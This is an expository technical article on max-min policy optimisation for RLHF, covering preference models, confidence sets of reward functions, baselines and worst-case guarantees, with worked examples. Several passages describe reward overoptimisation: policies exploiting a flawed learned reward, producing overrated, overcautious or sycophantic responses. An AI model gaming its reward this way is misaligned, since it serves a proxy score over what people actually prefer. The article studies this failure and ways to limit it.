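# Optimising a policy against the worst reward function consistent with the data

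## Learned rewards, overoptimisation and pessimism

Max-min policy optimisation is a method for training a policy when there are limited data about which outcomes people prefer. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each response to each prompt, or of each action in each state; a language model is one example. Many different reward functions, which score outcomes, can fit the same limited data. Each policy is rated by the lowest score it gets from any of these functions, and the aim is to find the policy whose lowest score is highest. The more common practice is to estimate a single reward function and train the policy to maximise it. That policy can end up producing responses that the estimate overrates, and the max-min method is one attempt to limit this failure.

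### From comparisons to a policy

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it collects more of a numerical reward, and in RLHF the reward has to come from people's judgements. Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that response under the policy $\pi$, and $r(x,y)$ is its reward. The true reward $r^*$ is the function that scores responses as the people concerned would. Nobody observes $r^*$, so annotators instead pick the better of two responses to the same prompt.

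The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent, so annotators may disagree with the true reward on close calls and rarely on clear ones.

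Given $N$ comparisons, with $y_i^w$ the winner and $y_i^l$ the loser of the $i$-th, the log-likelihood of a candidate reward function is

$$\ell(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w)-r(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

The learned reward $\hat r$ is the function that maximises this sum. In practice it is a neural network, usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs one number.

Only differences between rewards enter the formula. If two responses to a prompt have rewards 2 and 1, the first wins with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)=7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or 0.73. Adding 10 to both rewards gives $e^{12}/(e^{12}+e^{11})$, which is still 0.73 because the factor $e^{10}$ cancels. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any comparison probability, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, however many there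 are. Researchers who want to put several reward models on one scale have to fix the level by convention.

The second stage trains the policy. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts, and define the expected reward of a policy as

$$J(\pi;r)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Developers do not usually maximise $J(\pi;\hat r)$ alone. They start from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and maximise

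$$J(\pi;\hat r)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

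The exact solution to this objective is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$, though calculating it for a language model takes a lot of compute. If the reference policy gives probability 0.5 to each of two responses with learned rewards 2 and 1, then $\beta=0.5$ raises the probability of the first to 0.88, and $\beta=0.1$ raises it to more than 0.9999. Adding a constant to both rewards multiplies both weights by the same factor and leaves the policy unchanged, so the missing level of the reward does not matter at this stage.

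According to Rafailov and colleagues, the main reason for the penalty is that it keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate. The reward model is usually trained on comparisons of responses from the reference policy, so as the policy moves away from the reference policy, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the learned reward keeps rising. Measuring it with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, fitted smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to most of those labels, and optimised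 against the smaller models.

One of their two optimisation methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With $s$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in true reward followed

$$R(s)=s\,(a-b\,s),$$

with $a$ and $b$ depending on the reward model. The curve climbs to a peak at $s=a/2b$ and is back at its starting value by $s=a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose this form from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and then checked it at $n=60{,}000$, so the fit was a real prediction. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a slightly different shape, $s(a-b\log s)$, which also rises and then falls.

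Part of the explanation is ordinary selection. Write the learned reward of a response as its true reward plus an error. Whoever picks the response with the highest learned reward picks partly for high true reward and partly for a large positive error. When reward and error are independent and both normal, Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward rises with the learned reward at the rate

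$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

When the true reward and the error have equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real. The real fraction is never negative, so selection among errors of this kind makes the estimate too optimistic but cannot by itself lower the true reward.

True reward can fall with further optimisation when some responses are harder to judge than others. Suppose one response has a true reward of 1, which is estimated exactly. The alternatives all have a true reward of −1, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. With five alternatives, the chance that at least one looks better than the good response is about 11 per cent. With a hundred, it is about 90 per cent. Searching more alternatives makes a bad choice more likely, even though each estimate is as accurate as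 before. Something similar probably happens when a policy moves away from its reference, because there are far more unusual responses than familiar ones and the reward model's training data contain little evidence about them.

The KL penalty is a crude remedy for overoptimisation. It penalises divergence from the reference policy but ignores how uncertain the reward of a response is. Two equally large shifts therefore receive the same penalty, even if one is towards responses that annotators have compared thousands of times and the other is towards responses nobody has compared. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the true reward achieved at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

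More comparison data increases the achievable gain in true reward, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model the true rewards of responses as independent normal draws and prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log N, K\}}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. Allowing a divergence well above $\log N$ adds no further gain and risks overoptimisation. They also varied $N$ from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and found that the best true reward they could reach closely tracked $\sqrt{\log N}$, which grows by only about 40 per cent over that range. Their upper bound covers every rule for choosing responses from the comparisons, including cautious ones, so within that model caution can prevent losses but cannot raise the gain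 above the bound.

Policies still exploit imperfect rewards. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model over four rounds, which reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied the problem across four language models and fifteen datasets, and they include redundant and overcautious answers among its symptoms. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make the problem worse.

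### Pessimism

Pessimism means judging a policy by a low estimate of its value where the data leave the value uncertain. The idea took its present form in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed record of past actions and their results. In online learning, an overestimate tends to correct itself, because the policy tries the overrated action and the estimate drops when the reward is lower than predicted. Offline learning can't test the action, so the overestimate remains.

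*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) calls the resulting danger spurious correlation. A dataset may include a course of action that is unrelated to the best policy but earned a large reward by luck. The danger exists even in the multi-armed bandit, a problem with no states, where the only decision is which of several options ("arms") with unknown average rewards to choose.

Suppose two arms give rewards between 0 and 1. The first averaged 0.70 over a thousand trials, which gives an interval of 0.66 to 0.74 for its mean. The second averaged 0.90 over four trials, which gives a much wider interval of about 0.2 to 1. Choosing the arm with the higher average selects the second, even though it has only four trials, while choosing the arm whose interval has the higher lower end selects the first.

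*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, derives what this rule guarantees in two lines. Let $R(a)$ be the true mean of arm $a$ and $R^-(a)$ its lower bound, let $a^*$ be the best arm, and let $\hat a$ be the arm with the highest lower bound. If the intervals all contain the true means, then $R(\hat a)\ge R^-(\hat a)\ge R^-(a^*)$, and so

$$R(a^*)-R(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a^*)-R^-(a^*).$$

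The loss is at most the gap between the best arm's true value and its lower bound. This guarantee does not depend on uncertainty about the other arms, whereas the guarantee for choosing the arm with the highest estimate depends on the largest error over all arms. The same argument works with any other arm in place of $a^*$, so even if the data barely measure the best arm, the rule still does nearly as well as any good arm that they measure precisely.

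This property made pessimism popular, since earlier guarantees required data on the whole range of states and actions. Pessimism may not be the only way to get such results. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) suggests that it may have no special role in offline optimisation, though the paper finds it effective for guarantees relative to a chosen comparison policy.

RLHF has the same structure once annotation ends. The comparisons are fixed, but the policy changes and no one labels its new responses. A plain maximum-likelihood fit can badly overestimate the reward of a response that annotators compared only once and that won. The log-likelihood of that comparison keeps increasing as the response's reward rises, so the fit pushes the reward as high as the model permits unless other data limit it.

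Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extended pessimism to this setting in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume a linear reward, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is a list of weights to be learned and the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ numbers describing the response. In a language model, the feature vector is usually the output of the network just before its last layer. The expected reward of a policy is then $\theta^\top\bar\phi(\pi)$, where $\bar\phi(\pi)$ is the policy's average feature vector.

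How well the comparisons determine $\theta$ depends on the direction. Let $v_i=\phi(x_i,y_i^w)-\phi(x_i,y_i^l)$ be the feature difference in the $i$-th comparison, and collect these in the matrix $\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_i v_iv_i^\top$. The norm of a vector $u$ weighted by this matrix is

$$\|u\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\Sigma$ is large in directions where the compared responses differed a lot and small where they hardly differed. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the fitted weights satisfies $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\le C\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/N}$ for some constant $C$.

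Suppose there are two features, $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01, and the bound comes to 0.1. An error confined to the first weight can then be at most 0.1, but an error confined to the second can be as large as 1. If two feature vectors differ by $u$, their difference in reward is uncertain by at most $0.1\,\|u\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, which is 0.1 for a unit difference in the first feature and 1 for a unit difference in the second. Coverage is how well the data measure the reward differences that matter for a given policy. Here it is good when the policy depends on differences in the first feature and poor when it depends on differences in the second.

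Zhu and colleagues prove that, even when the data adequately cover the best policy, the policy that maximises the plain learned reward can fall short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, for any number $N > 1$ of comparisons. Under the same coverage condition, their pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

By then, offline reinforcement learning had two forms of pessimism. One subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated value of each action. The other uses the lowest value the whole policy could have under any function consistent with the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes the first as easier to compute when uncertainty intervals for individual actions are available, and says it is unclear whether the minimisation in the second is feasible in general.

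## Which reward functions are consistent with the data

To find a policy's lowest value under any reward function consistent with the data, we need a rule for which functions count as consistent. The usual rule is to use a confidence set, which is a set of reward functions built from the data so that it contains the true reward with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. Theorists build this set in two main ways. One is to keep every function that explains the annotators' choices almost as well as the best-fitting function does. The other, for rewards that are linear in known features, is to keep every list of weights within a certain distance of the estimated weights.

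### The likelihood set

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a class $\mathcal G$ of candidate reward functions, such as all those that a given neural network can represent. They keep every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a slack $\zeta$ of the maximum:

$$\mathcal R=\{r\in\mathcal G:\ \ell(r)\ge\ell(\hat r)-\zeta\}.$$

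Suppose annotators compare two responses 100 times and the first wins 73 times. The best estimate of the gap between the two rewards is $\log(73/27)$, or 0.99. With a slack of 3, the set contains every gap from 0.46 to 1.57. If they instead compare the responses only once and the first wins, the best fit is the largest gap the class allows, say 5. With the same slack, the set contains every gap from −2.96 to 5, so it includes functions that rate the winner far below the loser.

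The slack must be large enough that the true reward $r^*$ is unlikely to fall outside the set. If the class contains $M$ functions, a slack of $\log(M/\delta)$ keeps $r^*$ in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. When people choose according to $r^*$, the likelihood of any other candidate divided by the likelihood of $r^*$ averages 1, so by Markov's inequality this ratio exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$. Summing over the $M$ candidates, the probability that any candidate's log-likelihood exceeds that of $r^*$ by more than $\log(M/\delta)$ is at most $\delta$. For a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, a slack of about 16.8 is enough.

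Neural networks and linear functions form infinite classes. Zhan and colleagues replace $M$ with a bracketing number $\mathcal N_{\mathcal G}$, which counts how many narrow bands it takes to enclose the preference probabilities of every function in the class. They set

$$\zeta=c\,\log\!\big(\mathcal N_{\mathcal G}(1/N)/\delta\big),$$

where $1/N$ is the width of the bands and $c$ is a constant. For a linear reward with $d$ features, the logarithm of the bracketing number grows roughly as $d\log N$. The slack therefore rises slowly with the number of comparisons, while the log-likelihood of a function that predicts the comparisons badly falls behind in proportion to $N$. That is why the set shrinks as data accumulate.

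*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a related bound with an explicit constant. Over all the comparisons, the squared errors of the fitted preference probabilities sum to at most $\log(N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of reward functions in the class. With a million candidates and 10,000 comparisons, the typical error is at most about four percentage points. The corresponding error in the reward gap depends on how one-sided the comparison is. Moving the probability from 50 to 54 per cent takes a change of 0.16 in the reward gap, while moving it from 95 to 99 per cent takes a change of 1.65, so one-sided comparisons show clearly which response is better but only roughly by how much.

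### The ellipsoid for linear rewards

When the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$ with fixed features, Zhu and colleagues define the set directly in terms of the weights:

$$\Theta=\big\{\theta:\ \|\theta\|_2\le B,\ \ \|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le f\big\},\qquad f=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2N}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the matrix of feature differences from the previous section, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. A normalisation, explained below, also fixes the level of the reward. With $\lambda=0$, the squared distance is the average, over the compared pairs, of the squared difference between the reward gaps under $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$. So the radius $f$ limits how far a candidate may typically differ from the learned reward on the gaps that annotators judged.

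The first term under the square root is the statistical error. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves its contribution to the radius. More features widen the set because they give the model more ways to fit noise. The confidence level has little effect on the radius in a large model. With 4,096 features, raising it from 95 to 99.95 per cent increases the radius by less than 0.1 per cent.

The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward gaps that the class allows. If feature vectors have length at most $L$ and weights have length at most $B$, every reward lies within $LB$ of zero and every gap within $2LB$, which gives

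$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

(The paper's lemma has $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof correctly uses $2LB$.) For $LB=1$ this is 0.105, and for $LB=2.5$ it is 0.0066. Allowing the larger rewards makes this part of the radius 16 times as large, and offsetting that would take about 250 times as many comparisons.

The term $\lambda B^2$ comes from adding $\lambda I$ to $\Sigma$, which makes the matrix invertible when the comparisons leave some direction unmeasured. If $\Sigma$ is already invertible, $\lambda$ can be zero. Otherwise, Zhu and colleagues suggest the value that makes the two terms under the root equal. They do not specify the value of the constant $C$.

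The two sets are close relatives. Near the best fit, the log-likelihood falls by about

$$\tfrac12\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\big(v_i^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)\big)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the fitted probability that the winner of comparison $i$ wins. The likelihood set is therefore roughly an ellipsoid too, one in which evenly matched comparisons count most. In the example of 73 wins in 100, this approximation gives gaps from 0.44 to 1.55, against the exact 0.46 to 1.57. Zhu and colleagues replace every $p_i(1-p_i)$ with its smallest possible value $\gamma$, which makes the bound cruder and the formula simpler.

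The ellipsoid requires the reward to be linear in its parameters. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound with extra terms that do not shrink as the number of comparisons grows. The likelihood set does not require linearity. Training chooses a policy after looking at the data, and both sets can cover policies chosen this way. For the ellipsoid, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that all the bounds hold together whenever the true weights lie in the set.

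A small example shows the shape of the ellipsoid. Suppose an answer has two features, each 0 or 1, for whether it is correct and whether it is polite. Annotators only ever compare a correct, polite answer, $(1,1)$, with an incorrect, polite one, $(0,1)$. Every feature difference is $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, so

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The correct answer wins 73 per cent of the time, which gives correctness a weight of about 1. Politeness cancels out of every comparison, so every value of its weight fits equally well, and the fitted value depends only on where training started. We assume it is −0.5.

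With $\lambda=0.01$ and $f=0.2$, the ellipsoid extends $0.2/\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.2, either side of the correctness weight and $0.2/\sqrt{0.01}=2$ either side of the politeness weight. The correctness weight can therefore be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.2, and the politeness weight anywhere from −2.5 to 1.5. The limits on the politeness weight come from $\lambda$, not from the comparisons. If $\lambda$ were 0.0001 and the radius the same, the politeness range would extend 20 either side, and only the overall bound $B$ would limit it.

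### Why the objective subtracts baseline responses

Comparisons cannot detect a constant $c(x)$ added to the reward of every response to a prompt, so if the class allows such shifts, the likelihood set contains $r+c$ whenever it contains $r$. The shift changes the value of every policy by the same amount:

$$J(\pi;r+c)=J(\pi;r)+\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}[c(x)].$$

The adversary is the inner minimisation, pictured as a player who picks the reward function after seeing the policy. It can push every policy's value arbitrarily low by making $c$ very negative, so the minimum is minus infinity for every policy and cannot be used to rank them. Bounding the rewards makes the minimum finite, but the adversary can still lower the general level of reward, about which the comparisons contain no evidence.

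Zhan and colleagues therefore subtract the expected reward of baseline responses to the same prompts. If a distribution $\mu$ generates the baseline responses, the quantity to minimise becomes $J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)$, and the constant cancels. They recommend setting $\mu$ to the distribution that produced one of the two responses in each comparison, so that the objective depends on the kind of difference that annotators judged.

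For a single reward function, the subtraction does not affect which policy is best. In the max-min problem it can, because the adversary may choose a different reward function for each policy. For an ellipsoid, leaving aside the bound $B$, the lowest value is

$$\hat\theta^\top u-f\,\|u\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $u$ is the policy's average feature vector, less that of the baseline responses if there are any. The table applies this to four policies, each of which always gives the same kind of answer. The baseline is the incorrect, polite answer.

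| Answer | Learned reward | Lowest value, no baseline | Lowest value, baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, polite | 0.50 | −1.51 | 0.80 |
| Incorrect, polite | −0.50 | −2.50 | 0.00 |
| Correct, rude | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.51 |
| Incorrect, rude | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.50 |

Maximising the learned reward selects the correct, rude answer because of the accidental weight on politeness. Pessimism without a baseline selects the same answer, although annotators never saw a rude one. This happens because the politeness feature is 0 for rude answers, so the uncertain weight doesn't affect their reward. If the feature were coded as 1 for rude answers and 0 for polite ones, the uncertainty would affect the rude answers instead. Subtracting the baseline removes this dependence on coding and selects the correct, polite answer.

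Zhu and colleagues make the same point with a similar example. They subtract a fixed feature vector and suggest using the most common one in the data. They also describe a case with one prompt, where every response has its own weight. If chains of comparisons connect all the responses, the data determine the weights except for a constant added to all of them, which they remove by requiring the weights to sum to zero.

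### Features shared by both responses

The matrix $\Sigma$ uses feature differences for the same reason. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a different matrix. Their features are the usual ones for a language model, which they call last-layer embeddings. They add up a contribution from each response separately:

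$$M=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\phi_i^w(\phi_i^w)^\top+\phi_i^l(\phi_i^l)^\top\Big),$$

with $\phi_i^w$ and $\phi_i^l$ for the embeddings of the winner and the loser. Each bracket equals

$$\tfrac12(\phi_i^w-\phi_i^l)(\phi_i^w-\phi_i^l)^\top+\tfrac12(\phi_i^w+\phi_i^l)(\phi_i^w+\phi_i^l)^\top.$$

The comparison measured the part with the minus signs. It contains no information about what the two responses have in common, which the part with the plus signs also counts.

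In the example of correct and polite answers, dividing the sum by $N$ to put it on the same scale as $\Sigma$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the same $\lambda$ and radius as before, the correctness weight is now uncertain by ±0.28 and the politeness weight by ±0.20. Politeness appears better measured than correctness, even though every comparison tested correctness and none tested politeness. With the baseline subtracted, the lowest value is 0.72 for the correct, polite answer and 1.06 for the correct, rude one, so the method selects the rude answer again.

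More comparisons of the same kind make this worse. Zhang and colleagues do not divide by $N$, so at a fixed radius the apparent uncertainty about politeness falls towards zero as the data grow. A larger radius does not fix the problem. Enlarging the set until the politeness weight is uncertain by 2, as it was with feature differences, would make the correctness weight uncertain by 2.8.

The error in the proof comes from a step borrowed from the theory of bandits in which each trial reveals the outcome of a single action. The proof bounds the distance between the fitted and true weights by an expression built from the choice probabilities. Because the two probabilities in a comparison sum to 1, that expression depends on the embeddings only through their difference. Changing the politeness weight alone leaves the expression at zero but increases the distance, so the bound cannot hold in general.

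Their matrix detects responses whose embeddings are unlike any in the data, which may be why it was still useful in their experiments. Miao and colleagues, among others, use only feature differences.

Zhang and colleagues also subtract the reward of baseline responses to keep the method from becoming too pessimistic. They require these responses to have a positive true reward on average. That condition cannot be checked from comparisons, which do not determine the reward's zero point.

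### When the true reward is outside the set

Both constructions assume that the true reward is in the class of candidates, a condition called realisability. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption when they reuse the likelihood set in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*.

More data do not help if the class of reward functions does not contain the true reward. Suppose half the prompts ask for medical advice, where a correct answer is worth 2 more than an incorrect one, and half ask for jokes, where correctness is worth nothing. If the features record correctness but not the type of prompt, the correct answer wins 88 per cent of the medical comparisons and 50 per cent of the others. The pooled rate is 69 per cent, which gives a fitted weight of 0.80. As comparisons accumulate, the set of consistent weights shrinks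 towards 0.80 and excludes both 2 and 0, the true weights for medical prompts and jokes. A richer class is more likely to contain the true reward, but it requires a larger slack or radius, which makes the policy more cautious.

The sets also assume that people choose with the probabilities the model gives, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways in which they do not. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of rewards can reproduce. Annotators may also want different things. If half strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, the pooled comparisons look the same as indifference. According to a result cited there, identifying such a mixture of annotators requires rankings of three or more responses rather than pairwise comparisons.

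*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses in which the fitted reward is misleading. Response b beats d 98 per cent of the time, and d beats a 87 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, b would then have to beat a more than 99 per cent of the time, but it wins only 51 per cent. In comparisons between {a, b} and {c, d}, the average log-odds favour {a, b}, but the best-fitting reward function gives {a, b} the lower average reward, even with unlimited data. As the data grew, a confidence set around that function would shrink towards a reward that ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

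Repeated mistakes cause a related problem, because Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes that the labels are independent once the pairs are fixed. If one annotator's misconception decides a hundred comparisons, the formula for the radius still treats them as a hundred independent pieces of evidence, so the set is too small.

### How large the set should be

Even when all the assumptions hold, the formula for the radius does not give a usable number. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and $LB=1$, the radius without the $\lambda$ term is about 1.9 times the unknown constant $C$. Reward gaps lie between −2 and 2, so the set excludes very little unless $C$ is well below 1. The theory is more useful for determining the shape of the set and how fast it should shrink. Zhang and colleagues choose its size by experiment.

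In principle the best set is the smallest one that contains the true reward. In the example of correct and polite answers, with feature differences and the baseline subtracted, the method selects the correct, rude answer when the radius is below about 0.055, which is the same mistake as maximising the learned reward. Between 0.055 and about 1.0 it selects the correct, polite answer. If the true weight of politeness is 1 and the correctness weight is exactly right, the ellipsoid contains the true weights only when the radius is at least 0.15. A set that is slightly too small can therefore still lead to a good choice, but without a guarantee. With a radius above 1.0, every alternative has a lower worst-case value than the baseline, so the policy keeps giving incorrect answers even though annotators preferred the correct ones 73 per cent of the time.

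## The max-min objective and what it guarantees

Given a confidence set $\mathcal R$ and a distribution $\mu$ of baseline responses, the max-min objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \big[J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)\big].$$

The formula describes a two-move game. The developer first picks a policy, which fixes the probability of every response to every prompt. The adversary sees the policy and then picks one reward function from the set to score all of the policy's responses and all of the baseline responses. The adversary can't score medical prompts with one function and jokes with another unless a single function in the set combines the two.

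Let $D(\pi;r)=J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)$ be the policy's advantage over the baseline under $r$. Its worst-case value is

$$\underline D(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}D(\pi;r),$$

and the max-min policy $\hat\pi$ is the policy for which this number is highest.

### Why the best policy may be random

When the reward function is known, a policy's value is an average of the rewards of its responses, so always giving the best response is at least as good as any mixture. This is no longer true when an adversary picks the function after seeing the policy. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows this with an example that has two actions, A and B, and two possible reward functions. Under one function A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and under the other the rewards are reversed. If a policy chooses A with probability $x$, its worst-case value is

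$$\min\{x,\,1-x\}.$$

Always choosing A or always choosing B has a worst-case value of 0. Choosing between them with a fair coin earns an expected 1/2 under either reward function, which is the best possible worst-case value.

The coin toss is best only because the policy gets no feedback on which function is true. Grand-Clément points out that if the choice were repeated and the policy observed its rewards, it could toss the coin once and then keep or switch its action depending on the reward. In RLHF, no one scores the policy's responses once annotation has ended, so it can't learn this way.

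Randomisation also appears in the example of correct and polite answers from the previous section. Among policies that always give the same kind of answer, the correct, polite answer had the highest worst-case value, 0.801. If the policy gives a correct but rude answer a fraction $s$ of the time, the worst-case value becomes

$$1+0.5\,s-0.2\sqrt{0.99+100\,s^2}.$$

This peaks at about 0.807 when $s$ is 0.026, so the max-min policy is rude about once in forty answers. The learned reward is 0.5 higher for rude answers, and a very small amount of rudeness hardly increases the uncertainty. Above $s = 0.026$, the uncertainty grows faster than the expected gain.

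Because one function scores the whole policy, the best behaviour on one prompt can depend on the other prompts. Another of Grand-Clément's examples, with its two states recast as prompts, shows how. The set contains one reward function for each number $t$ between 0 and 1:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | $1-t$ | $-1$ |
| Prompt 2 | $0$ | $2t-1$ |

If users only send prompt 2, the adversary can set $t=0$ and make B worth −1, so the best policy always gives A. If the two prompts are equally common, giving A to both earns $(1-t)/2$ on average, which the adversary can reduce to 0 by setting $t=1$. Giving A to prompt 1 and choosing A or B with equal probability on prompt 2 earns 1/4 on average for every $t$, because raising $t$ makes A worse on prompt 1 and B better on prompt 2, and the two effects cancel. The best policy for prompt 2 therefore changes when prompt 1 becomes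 common, which never happens when the reward function is known.

### Deriving the guarantee

The guarantee compares $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi$, such as the best one. It assumes that the true reward $r^*$ is in the set. The adversary could then have chosen $r^*$, so the true value of $\hat\pi$ is at least its worst-case value. That worst-case value is at least as high as the worst-case value of $\pi$, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest of all:

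$$D(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \ge\ \underline D(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \underline D(\pi).$$

The baseline's value cancels when we compare two policies under the same reward function, so

$$J(\pi;r^*)-J(\hat\pi;r^*)=D(\pi;r^*)-D(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \le\ D(\pi;r^*)-\underline D(\pi).$$

The right-hand side is at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of $\pi$ across the set, so the max-min policy can fall short of $\pi$ by at most that difference. As with the arms earlier, the bound does not depend on how much the value of any other policy, including $\hat\pi$, varies across the set.

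In the example of correct and polite answers, the advantage of always giving the correct, polite answer ranges from 0.80 to 1.20 across the reward functions in the set. The max-min policy is therefore guaranteed to do at most 0.40 worse than always giving that answer. For the correct, rude answer, the advantage ranges from −0.51 to 3.51, so the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 4.02.

The argument still holds if we can compute only a lower bound $L(\pi)$ on the minimum. Maximising $L$ gives a policy whose shortfall is at most $D(\pi;r^*)-L(\pi)$. This guarantee is weaker when $L$ is far below the true minimum, but still valid. If $L$ is sometimes above the minimum, the first inequality can fail, because the policy's true value may be lower than the number used to select it.

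### Where the learned reward fails

For linear rewards and an ellipsoid of radius $f$, the members of the set disagree about $\pi$ by at most twice the radius times the norm of $u$, the difference in average features between $\pi$ and the baseline, so

$$J(\pi;r^*)-J(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \le\ 2f\,\|u\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that this bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. When the comparisons cover $\pi$ well, the norm stays moderate as data accumulate, and the loss shrinks with the radius, roughly as $\sqrt{d/N}$ for $d$ features and $N$ comparisons.

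The policy that maximises the learned reward has no such guarantee. The loss of at least 0.1 mentioned earlier comes from a problem with one prompt and four responses:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Annotators compare A with B in all but one of the $N$ comparisons, and B with C in the remaining one. The true weight of the first feature is −1, but only the comparison of B with C gives evidence about it. B wins that comparison by chance about 27 per cent of the time. When B wins, the maximum-likelihood fit typically makes the weight positive, which raises the learned rewards of A and B above those of C and D. A policy that maximises the learned reward then picks A or B and loses at least 1 relative to D. This keeps the average loss above 0.1, however many comparisons of A with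 B are added.

The max-min policy handles this case well. With C as the baseline, a single comparison leaves the weight of the first feature so uncertain that A and B have worst-case values below zero. The policy can get zero by giving C, which is only 0.1 worse than the best response. D's advantage over C is the weight of the second feature, which is also what the many comparisons of A with B measure. With enough of these comparisons, the worst-case value of D rises above zero and the policy switches to D, even though no annotator compared D with anything.

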